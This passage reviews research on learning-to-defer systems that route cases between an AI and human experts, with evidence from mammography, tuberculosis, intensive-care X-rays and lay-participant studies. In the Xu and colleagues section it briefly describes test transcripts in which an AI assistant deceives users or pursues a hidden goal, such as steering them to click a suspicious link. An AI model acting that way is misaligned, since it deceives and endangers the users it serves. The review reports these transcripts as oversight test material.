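In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) credit two earlier papers with fixing this underfitting. The first, from 2022, adjusts the deferral rule after training. The second, from 2024 and by most of their own team, changes the loss. The 2026 paper shows that with several experts, underfitting occurs even when consulting an expert carries no penalty.

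The standard loss for several experts has a "defer" option for each expert and rewards every expert who was right. In the scan example, adding the doctor reduced the outputs for "ill" and "healthy" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.39 and 0.17. With 20 such doctors, the total weight would be 17 and those outputs would shrink to 0.041 and 0.018, so the network would have to learn to distinguish illness from health by a gap of about two percentage points.

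Liu and colleagues' remedy, called PiCCE, rewards only one expert per training case, the one the network currently scores highest among those who were right. The total weight then never exceeds 2, however many experts there are. The proof that PiCCE is consistent needs an extra condition, roughly that the best expert for a case also adds the most to the chance that someone in a group is right.

In a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Liu and colleagues simulated experts who each specialised in a few dog breeds. Under the standard loss, going from four experts to 20 raised the team's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%, even though the extra experts brought new skills. With PiCCE, the same increase in experts lowered the error rate from 42.1% to 41.3%.

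They also used recorded answers from human annotators on two biomedical image collections, MiceBone and Chaoyang. On MiceBone, increasing the number of annotators from two to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the standard loss but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. With eight annotators, PiCCE also kept 61% of the images rather than handing them to people, compared with 44% for the standard loss. On Chaoyang, the error rate with eight annotators was 2.0% with PiCCE and 3.4% with the standard loss.

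A related paper, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), drops the single list of answers and experts. It treats learning to answer and learning when an expert adds something as separate tasks.

### Getting human answers, and keeping them current

The correct answer to a training case and the person's answer must come from different sources. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the correct answer and another radiologist's reading as the person's answer, which requires at least four readings of every image.

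One way to collect fewer human answers is to predict the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag had crowd workers' answers for 5,000 photographs and only the correct labels for another 50,000. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when a person would be wrong, used it to fill in the larger set, and then trained the team on both. The team reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% when assigning cases by comparing confidence.

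*PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) predicts a person's answer from a table of that person's past mistakes. Suppose the AI gives a picture a 70% chance of showing a dog and a 30% chance of showing a deer. If the person says "dog" for 90% of dogs and 20% of deer, the chance that they will say "dog" here is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. PLACO uses such predictions to choose which people to ask, then combines their real answers with the AI's. The table is easy to build, but it treats a person's mistakes as depending only on what the picture shows, so it cannot represent someone who recognises deer well except in blurred pictures.

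Other researchers do not use human answers. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) used a fixed penalty for deferring and measured overall performance as if every deferred patient received the correct diagnosis. They call this learning to defer, but it brings back Chow's assumption that the person is equally good at every case.

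Even a complete set of answers goes out of date, because staff gain experience, get tired and leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes the standard set-up as a fixed pool of experts, each represented by an unchanging rule that turns a case into an answer, although some methods can adapt to a new person from a few of their answers. A new version of the AI also changes which cases are worth deferring. If the two error predictions are separate, the designer can update one and keep the other, whereas a jointly trained network has to be retrained for both.

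Once the system is running, people answer only the cases it defers, so new records no longer show how well they would do on the cases it handles itself. To keep estimates of human accuracy current, the designer has to send people a random sample of those cases as well.

### Confidence in language models

An organisation that uses a large language model often cannot retrain it, so it cannot train the model and the deferral rule together. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes this joint training from a two-stage approach, which leaves an existing predictor unchanged and learns only when to defer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) treats the already trained predictor as one more expert in the pool. In either case, the deferral rule needs a measure of the model's confidence, and there are three common ways to get one.

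A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a yes-or-no question, a designer can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence in "yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This works less well for longer answers, because a sentence's probability applies only to its exact wording. "1648" and "It was in 1648" are the same answer but split the probability between them.

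The designer can also prompt the model to output a probability that its answer is correct. This doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers, but the model generates the figure as text, and it may bear little relation to how often the model is right.

A third option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers mean the same thing, even if the wording differs, the confidence is 70%. This multiplies the computation needed, and a model that has firmly learned something false will give the same wrong answer every time and so receive a high confidence score.

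Liu, Gallego and Barbieri's work shows a similar limit with an older kind of language model. They trained 50 networks to detect heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries and deferred patients on whom the networks disagreed. The networks were unanimous on about 40% of patients, so the method could not rank those patients and could defer only the others.

Whatever its source, the raw confidence score usually needs recalibrating on questions the designer has set aside. If the model is right on only 72% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, the system should treat 90% as 72%. It should then defer those cases to a person who is right 80% of the time, though it would have kept them before recalibration. The set-aside questions need to resemble the ones users will ask.

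In guided deferral, which Strong, Men and Noble proposed for medical reports in 2025, a language model classifies the reports it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to a clinician along with guidance. Clinicians' past answers, given without guidance, may not predict how accurate they will be with it, so the designer has to collect answers from clinicians who have read the guidance.

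## Has deferral beaten people and AI working alone?

The easiest way to compare a deferring team with people and AI working alone is to run the AI on cases that people have already judged, then calculate how many the team would have got right under a given deferral rule. Researchers can compare rules fairly this way because they apply each one to the same cases and human answers. But they have to assume that people would give the same answers as part of a team.

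### Mammograms and tuberculosis X-rays

One of the broadest tests of this sort in medicine evaluated CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system developed mostly at Google and DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023. CoDoC is added to a diagnostic program without changing it. For each past case, it needs the program's score, the clinician's verdict and the true outcome, but not the image. It estimates whether the program or the clinician is more likely to be right at each level of the score, and smooths these estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort them. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician is more likely to be right, typically in the middle of the scale.

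The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. In the UK, two people read each exam, the second knowing the first's opinion, and a third may make the final decision. Within 39 months, 414 of the women had a confirmed breast cancer, and the original readers had missed about a third of these. A human-AI team could therefore find cancers that the clinic had missed. This was impossible in Leibig and colleagues' data because the clinic had found every cancer.

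The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for this test and some of the others that Dvijotham and colleagues ran.

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, set for fewer false alarms | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| England, set to find more cancers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
| US centre new to the AI, set for fewer false alarms | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
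| New York hospital | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, program 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, program 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

The top row is the clearest win. Both of the team's figures are higher than the clinic's and the AI's. Among these women that comes to about 200 fewer false alarms and three more cancers found, while the number of human readings per exam drops from 2.1 to 0.7. (The paper puts the cut in false alarms at 25%, although its specificities imply about 20%.)

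In the second row, the team finds about 14 more cancers than the clinic but raises about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count the team's specificity as no worse than the clinic's because their test allows a fall of up to five percentage points. A fall of five points would more than double the number of false alarms in a programme where 3.9% of healthy women get one.

The American results are encouraging but rest on less evidence. The AI did worse at the US centre than in England, but the team still outperformed both the people and the AI working alone once the deferral rule had been trained on local cases. The diagnostic program needed no retraining. The New York test used another developer's AI, but it included only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points.

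The study of tuberculosis screening is the most informative about when deferral fails. It used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, with readings by radiologists and scores from five commercial programs. The task was to decide who should have a laboratory test. All five programs outperformed the radiologists. Deferring to radiologists raised the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 points at nearly the same sensitivity, and required one human reading for every three or four people. For the two most accurate programs, deferral did not significantly improve on the AI alone. Program 5 in the table illustrates why, since the team raised fewer false alarms but also missed more tuberculosis.

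Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped with those two programs. They let the rule defer in as many as ten separate ranges of the AI's confidence score and fitted it to the same cases they tested it on. Fitting a rule this way inflates its measured accuracy, so they treated the result as an upper limit for any rule that uses only the AI's confidence. That limit was barely above the AI's accuracy alone. A router that examined the X-ray itself might still have done better. The patients and radiologists were the same for all five programs, so the difference in results must come from the programs.

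When trained on many past cases, CoDoC did about as well as a simple search for the best confidence thresholds. This is consistent with the small differences between training methods on real data. CoDoC's smoothing helped on the New York exams, where data were scarce.

All of these teams are hypothetical. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the research as "purely theoretical" and say none of it took place in working clinics. Google funded the study.

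### Chest X-rays in intensive care

In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023), Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues also used recorded readings, but they report how the physicians and the AI each did on the cases the AI was unsure of. They studied acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure that kills about 40% of patients and that doctors often miss. Nine physicians judged 414 X-rays from 115 patients at the University of Michigan, with at least six judging each image. The researchers scored each physician against the majority verdict of the others.

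The physicians rated each image from 1 (certainly not the syndrome) to 8 (certainly the syndrome). The researchers converted the AI's calibrated probability to the same scale and treated the AI as unsure when its rating was 4 or 5, which corresponds to a probability between about 36% and 64%. This was the case for 20.8% of images.

On those images, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%. The physicians did worse than their 80.8% average across all images, but the AI's accuracy fell further. The scoring formula predicts a team gain of 2.1 points, which is 20.8% of the cases times the physicians' 10.2-point advantage. The actual gain matched this to within rounding, with the AI alone scoring 84.7% and the team 86.9%. So physicians who were less accurate than the AI overall still raised the team's accuracy above the AI's, as Person A did in the worked example.

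Farzaneh and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which a physician judges every image and the AI takes over when the physician is unsure. This team scored 82.4%, less than the AI alone. On the images physicians were unsure of, the AI scored 79.4% and the physicians 62.6%. But physicians said they were unsure on only 5.6% of images, so the AI took over few of them, and some physicians were often confident when wrong. The physicians did not know that a low confidence rating might pass an image to the AI, and they might have rated their confidence differently if they had.

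A weighted average of the two ratings did marginally better than deferral, at 87.1%, but it requires a physician to read every image rather than a fifth of them.

The team got about nine more images right out of 414 than the AI did alone. The 95% confidence intervals are 83.5% to 90.3% for the team and 80.6% to 88.7% for the AI, so a larger study could find a much smaller difference. Eight of the nine physicians did better with the AI deferring to them than they did alone, three of them by a statistically significant margin. When most physicians made the same mistake, however, the study counted it as the correct answer. The physicians could also consult other clinical information about the patient, while the AI had only the image. That may explain their advantage on the ambiguous images, and a physician who saw only the X-ray might not have it.

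### General questions and lay participants

The physicians in the Michigan study trailed the AI by four points. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral where the AI was much further ahead. They wanted to know whether people can help oversee AI systems, so they used a wide range of difficult tasks. Their 1,586 items included questions about long documents, graduate-level science, facts that require a web search, and transcripts of conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone.

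The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. It answered each item 20 times and gave a confidence level each time. Xu and colleagues took the most common answer and its average confidence, then recalibrated that confidence. More than 420 people, recruited online and not chosen for expertise, supplied at least three answers to each item. The researchers used 40% of the items to set thresholds and tested several routing rules on the remaining 952.

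A majority vote of the participants was right on 49.9% of these items, and the AI alone was right on 68.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of four items out of 952 over the AI alone. In Xu and colleagues' breakdown by task, three of the four were web-search questions and one was a science question.

A gain this small could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% probability of detecting it. They had aimed for at least 1,500 items, enough to detect the 1.6-point gain in an earlier fact-checking experiment, but had only 952 test items. The result therefore doesn't establish that routing helped, and it shows no sign of the larger gains seen in mammography.

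This is partly because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router would have scored about 78%. But the rules achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The rest of the explanation is that the AI's confidence was distributed in much the same way over its right and wrong answers. On the deception transcripts, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In one set of transcripts, where an assistant had a hidden goal such as getting the user to click a suspicious link, people were slightly more accurate than the AI, at 83.3% against 81.7%. Every rule for routing to unaided people still left the team at 81.7%.

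Xu and colleagues took roughly the tenth of items from each source on which the AI was least confident, and tested on 122 of them. The AI was right on 37.7% and individual participants on 28.4%. A simple threshold would defer these items first, and handing them all over would have lowered accuracy. In Michigan, by contrast, physicians also found the AI's uncertain images harder, but they were still ten points more accurate than the AI on them.

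People and the AI had different strengths. Participants did well on questions that a single search could answer and noticed everyday signs of fraud or manipulation. The AI was better at answering questions that needed several searches and at spotting technical threats. A router based on question type might therefore find cases that one based on confidence misses. Xu and colleagues found these patterns in disagreements they had already observed, so the idea still needs testing on new items.

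Experts would probably have done better than the study's lay participants on the science questions, so deferral would have had more to gain. But a stronger model than GPT-5-mini would leave fewer errors for people to correct. Most of the items also came from public collections, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

### Helping people with the uncertain items

Because unaided people did badly on the low-confidence items, Xu and colleagues tried two ways of helping them. In the simpler one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer.

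This raised the accuracy of individual participants from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was much smaller when several people answered each question and their majority vote was used. Xu and colleagues report that the majority vote was right on 43 of 122 items (35.2%) without help and 47 (38.5%) with it. The AI alone was right on 46.

The improvement came mainly on items the AI had answered correctly, where participants gained 17.4 points. On items it had answered wrongly, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. A team needs people most on the items the AI gets wrong, because copying a correct answer adds nothing to what the AI could do alone. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Suggestions were more useful when they reduced the work of checking, for example by pointing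 to one claim to look for in a long text.

In the other method, subtask delegation, the AI split each item into smaller questions, nearly nine on average. The AI answered those it was at least 80% confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI then assembled a final answer.

The results varied widely. Compared with unaided people, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 on web-search questions, but fell from 50.0% to 8.3% on graduate-level science. On the deception transcripts it fell to zero, because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Some of these groups contain only a handful of items, so the figures are rough. But the failure on deception would recur with more items, because people can't answer a question that the AI has left out.

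Xu and colleagues write that both suggestions and subtask delegation improved human accuracy on the low-confidence items, but their appendix contradicts this for subtask delegation. With that method, majority accuracy across all 122 items fell from 35.2% to 29.5%, and individual accuracy fell from 28.4% to 26.3%. When the researchers applied the routing rules using the answers from each method, accuracy on the full test set was 69.3% with suggestions and 69.2% with subtasks, no better than with unaided people.

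### Breast screening, from simulation to clinic

Studies based on recorded answers don't show what happens when people work alongside the AI. Researchers have gone furthest in testing this in breast screening. After Leibig and colleagues' simulation, Eisemann and colleagues conducted PRAIM, a German study in which working radiologists used a later version of the same program. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which gives the full results of MASAI, a randomized trial of a different AI system in about 106,000 Swedish women. The studies differ in what the AI was allowed to do.

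| | What the AI decided | What radiologists saw | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | The result of every exam it was confident about, in simulation | Nothing from the AI | Team, one radiologist, AI alone |
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | No results | "Normal" tags, and alerts on suspicious exams they had passed | Two radiologists with and without AI support |
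| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | How many radiologists read each exam, but no results | Risk scores and marks on suspicious areas | AI-supported reading and two radiologists without AI |

Only the simulation tests deferral in the strict sense, and only it includes a score for the AI alone. The team beat both the AI and the radiologist. Leibig and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds on one set of exams and measured the result on others, so the gain didn't come from fitting the thresholds to the test exams. The gain also held across eight screening sites and three makes of X-ray machine.

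Dutch researchers have since run a similar test on more than 40,000 past exams. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that a strategy based on the AI's confidence cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. The strategy therefore saved time but did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that some exams were hard for both the AI and the radiologists. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was less certain about.

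PRAIM used the program in the clinic, but to give radiologists advice on selected exams. The 17.6% rise in cancer detection is good evidence that radiologists can do better with this program than without it. It is weaker evidence about deferral, partly because deferral concerns the exams the AI is unsure of, and the radiologists got no help on those. The AI's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of those in the AI-supported group, but each alert concerned an exam on which the AI was confident and the radiologist had disagreed. Another reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

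The comparison also relies heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI-supported software, so the two groups of women differed. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. The recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues then reweighted the exams so that the groups matched in who had read them and how the AI had classified them. This more than doubled the advantage in detection, to 6.7 with AI support against 5.7 without, and made the recall rate slightly lower with AI support, at 37.4 against 38.3.

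Eisemann and colleagues had good reason to adjust, because the choice of software was related to the AI's classification. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis in several other ways, and a comparison with no real AI effect to detect gave an estimate close to zero. Still, an adjustment that reverses one of the main results leaves more room for doubt than a randomized comparison would.

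Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 8% (confidence interval -4% to 21%). Some of these early cancers would never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate overstates the benefit to the women if many of the extra cases are harmless.

MASAI assigned AI support at random, which removes the doubt about who got it. Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The percentages are based on totals that include cancers found between screening rounds, so they account for ones the radiologists missed. Cancers found between rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The cancer news outlet ecancer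 reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload.

The trial shows that the whole AI-supported procedure outperformed standard reading, but it can't isolate the effect of deferral. The AI gave each exam a risk score. One radiologist read most exams, and two read those with the highest scores. At least one radiologist read every exam, so the AI decided no cases alone. The exams that got a second reader were the most suspicious, not necessarily the ones where the AI's prediction was uncertain, because a very high score can be a confident prediction. Most exams in the AI group also had fewer readers than under standard reading, and those readers saw AI scores and marks that radiologists in the other group did not, so the trial can't show which change was responsible for the better results.

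Separating the effects of these parts would require more groups. One would have the AI close the exams it confidently rated normal, with no radiologist reading them. Another would use the AI's scores to assign readers but hide its marks. A third would let the AI decide every exam, to measure how it performs alone. In PRAIM, the modelled scenario in which every "normal" tag became final is closest to the first, but the radiologists could see the tags when they read those exams.

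### What usually happens when people and AI work together

Studies of single systems are a poor guide to how often human-AI teams succeed, because researchers tend to build and publish promising systems. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a broader base rate by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

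On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of its two members, but 0.64 better than people alone. Both can be true because the AI was often the better member, so a combination could improve on people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Studies that compare a team only with unaided people, as PRAIM and MASAI do, would not show that shortfall.

Combining people and AI tended to improve on both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. On tasks that involved making a decision, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results were better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

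This base rate needs a large correction before it can be used to forecast results for deferral. In most of the experiments, the person saw the AI's output and then gave the final answer, whereas under strict deferral the AI gives the final answer on the cases it keeps. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, which is too few to estimate a separate base rate for deferral.

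The split fits some of the deferral results. The two best tuberculosis programs gained nothing from radiologists, and GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing from lay participants it outscored by 19 points. The Michigan team is an exception. It beat the AI, its more accurate member, because the physicians were more accurate than the AI on the deferred images. Most of the pooled experiments did not select which cases to send to people, so they could not have shown this advantage. They also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few tested systems similar to current language models.

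## Do people decide deferred cases as well as they would without the AI?

Unlike the people who supplied the recorded answers, people in a real human-AI team know that the AI has deferred the case to them. They may also see an unusual mix of cases, because the AI decides the rest. Both could affect how they answer.

Testing this requires comparing people's answers to the same cases with and without the AI. The physicians in the intensive care study scored lower on the X-rays the AI was unsure of, but they didn't know which ones they were, so the drop shows only that those images were harder. Four experiments come closer to this comparison, with mixed results. Knowing that the AI had deferred slightly improved volunteers' accuracy on wildlife photographs and made no detectable difference on photographs of everyday objects. Hospital clinicians missed more treatments when an AI deferred to them.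 Volunteers classifying galaxies made more mistakes when most of the deferred images had the same answer.

### Telling people that the AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and gave each 80 photographs that the wildlife camera system had deferred. Each person judged 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The researchers paired messages with photographs at random, in four arrangements, so that no message went mainly with the hard photographs.

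Participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs when they saw no message and 61.9% when they saw only the note that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. They didn't measure how long people spent on each image, so this remains a guess.

Part of the 3.5-point difference may be a loss on the photographs without the note instead of a gain on those with it. The researchers didn't tell participants that the AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, so someone who saw the note on some of them may have assumed that the others were easy and taken less care. Under strict deferral, people see only deferred cases, so there would be no such contrast.

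Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, about what they would have scored by guessing.

An AI's prediction can correct or mislead only people who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Without a message, people were wrong on about a third of the photographs the AI got right and right on about half of those it got wrong. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. In both cases, the net change was about one in six of the answers that would have contradicted the AI. The loss could therefore have been larger than the gain because people had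 more right answers to lose, even if they were no more gullible when the AI was wrong.

The sample makes deferral look more useful than it was. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred in the full test set. If the sample had matched that rate, people who saw no prediction would have scored about 59.6%, two points more than the AI. Because the system deferred 1% of images, a gain of 3.5 points on those images adds 0.035 points to team accuracy. The same gain would add 0.7 points for a team that deferred 20% of its cases.

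Two experts who work with these photographs took the same test, and both did better with the note about deferral, although the messages affected them somewhat differently than they affected the volunteers. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

### The message and the choice of cases

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of knowing about deferral from the effect of receiving different cases. Their AI sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as airplane and bear. It chose which images to defer by comparing its own predicted errors with a person's, a method from Raghu and colleagues.

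The 196 online participants labelled 20 images each. One group received deferred images and knew that the AI had passed them on. Another group received images from the same deferred set but was told nothing about the AI's role. A third group labelled images drawn at random from the whole test set.

The informed group was right on 84.5% of its images, the uninformed group on 83.7% and the group with random images on 67.1%. The informed group's 17-point advantage over the random-image group came almost entirely from which images people received. In the wildlife and intensive care studies, the AI deferred when it was unsure, and people found those cases hard too. In this study, the deferred images were easier than average for people because the system had taken human strengths into account. The AI would have been right on only 60% of them.

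The team scored 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone and 67.1% for people alone. This result shows complementarity with live participants and supports training a router on human answers. Based on these figures, the AI appears to have deferred about 17% of the images.

Knowing about the deferral made a difference of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. But the study was too small to rule out an effect like the one in the wildlife experiment. If the groups were about equal in size, the spread of scores gives a margin of error of about four points in either direction.

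Hemmer and colleagues also measured self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task well. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 5.3 in the informed group, 5.4 in the uninformed group and 4.6 in the group with random images. Participants with deferred images were slightly more satisfied with the task. The researchers conclude that deferral made people more confident in their ability, which then improved their accuracy. Their statistical analysis is compatible with this, but participants rated their self-efficacy after labelling the images. Someone who has just recognised most of 20 photographs has good reason to feel capable, so the easier images could explain both the accuracy and the confidence.

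### More missed treatments

Doctors often have to consider several diagnoses for one patient, and an AI may give an opinion on some and defer on others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026). The clinicians read cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing). For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause, and whether to give the standard treatment for each. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

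Each clinician decided nine cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for every diagnosis, from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before continuing, they had to confirm they understood that the AI might have predicted either way when it deferred. The clinicians made every decision themselves, even when they saw a score, so the study tested selective advice rather than strict deferral.

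The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. Of the AI's 135 scores for the 45 patients, they withheld 28, including all the wrong ones and a few correct ones (about 11% of the 28). This let them study how clinicians respond to deferral without the results depending on how good a particular deferral rule was. A real rule would have to work without the correct diagnoses, so it would withhold more correct scores and show some wrong ones.

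The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was one of those 28.

| | No AI | Scores shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

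Seeing the mostly wrong scores lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points, an example of automation bias. Deferral recovered five of those points, bringing accuracy to 55%, which was not significantly different from the 62% clinicians reached without AI. Deferral also brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

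The results for diagnosis are more reassuring. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had registered as their main outcome before collecting data, returned almost to its level without AI. The rate of missed diagnoses was seven points higher under deferral than without AI, but the rate of false diagnoses was seven points lower. This suggests that clinicians became more reluctant to diagnose a disease but no worse at telling who had one. The study is therefore better evidence that deferral changes the balance of errors than that it lowers accuracy.

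Practice or tiredness could also explain even the change in the balance, because the unaided cases always came first. The random assignment protects only the comparison between the two groups that used the AI, and those groups missed needed treatments about equally often. A third group that decided all nine cases without AI would have shown whether clinicians miss more needed treatments later in the session.

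Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or, through availability bias, the diagnoses with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. A clinician who saw a high score for pneumonia and a deferral on heart failure might have settled for pneumonia. The second explanation applies only when an AI gives some of its opinions on a patient and withholds others, so it would not apply to a radiologist who receives a deferred mammogram with no scores.

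Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than without AI (1.17). A sense of difficulty may have made the wildlife volunteers concentrate, but the clinicians still missed more treatments when the AI deferred.

The rise in missed treatments came mostly from clinicians who said they had never used a decision support tool in their practice. Among these 181 people, the share of treatments missed rose from 30% without AI to 43% under deferral. Among the 78 who had used one, it rose from 35% to 37%. People may learn from experience what a deferral means, but Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test whether the difference between the groups was significant. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. Professional role is unlikely to explain the difference, since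 missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Jabbour and colleagues asked about decision support tools in general, so some of the experienced clinicians may never have used one that defers.

Clinicians working without AI were right on 62% of the 28 difficult treatment decisions in the table and 76% of the other 107, where the AI's score was nearly always right. As in the wildlife study, people had more trouble where the AI did. When the AI deferred on the difficult decisions and showed its scores for the rest, clinicians' accuracy on the rest rose to 83%. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. Clinicians did better overall with a deferring AI than with none, at least when the researchers used the right answers to choose which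 scores to withhold.

### When most deferred cases have the same answer

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti and colleagues trained three kinds of deferral rule on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The AI's training data had few examples of the condition, and its predictions about it were less certain.

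If collapsed lungs were equally rare among the new images, they would appear in roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred set. A radiologist would then see them several times as often as in the full set, though most of the deferred images would still show no collapsed lung. When the AI defers 10% of cases, a condition present in 3% of all cases can make up at most about a third of the deferred set.

A class that is scarce in the training data but common in use can make up most of the deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues showed this with an AI that classified images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. When they made one kind scarce in the training data, its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the deferral rules, and from 46% to 67% under the rule that compares predicted errors.

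They then tested whether such lopsided sets affect people. Each of 226 online participants classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, without feedback. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had "decided it was safer/better to involve a human decision maker", but were not told how many galaxies of each kind to expect. Depending on their group, they saw equal numbers of both kinds, 90% smooth galaxies or 90% non-smooth ones.

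| Deferred set | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others in their rows.)

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common and better on the rare kind. Overall accuracy was about ten points lower in the unbalanced sets, but the overall effect of group was not significant in the main statistical analysis (p = 0.735). The interaction between group and kind of galaxy was significant (p < 0.001).

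These results are compatible because the main analysis gives both kinds of galaxy equal weight. Averaged that way, accuracy is 75% for the balanced set, 74% for the mostly smooth set and 72% for the mostly non-smooth set, so the groups differ little. Team accuracy, however, counts every case once, and nine-tenths of the cases in a lopsided set are the kind that people got wrong more often. The drop of about ten points is therefore the relevant figure for a designer. A second analysis that ignored the kind of galaxy did find a significant effect of group (p = 0.007).

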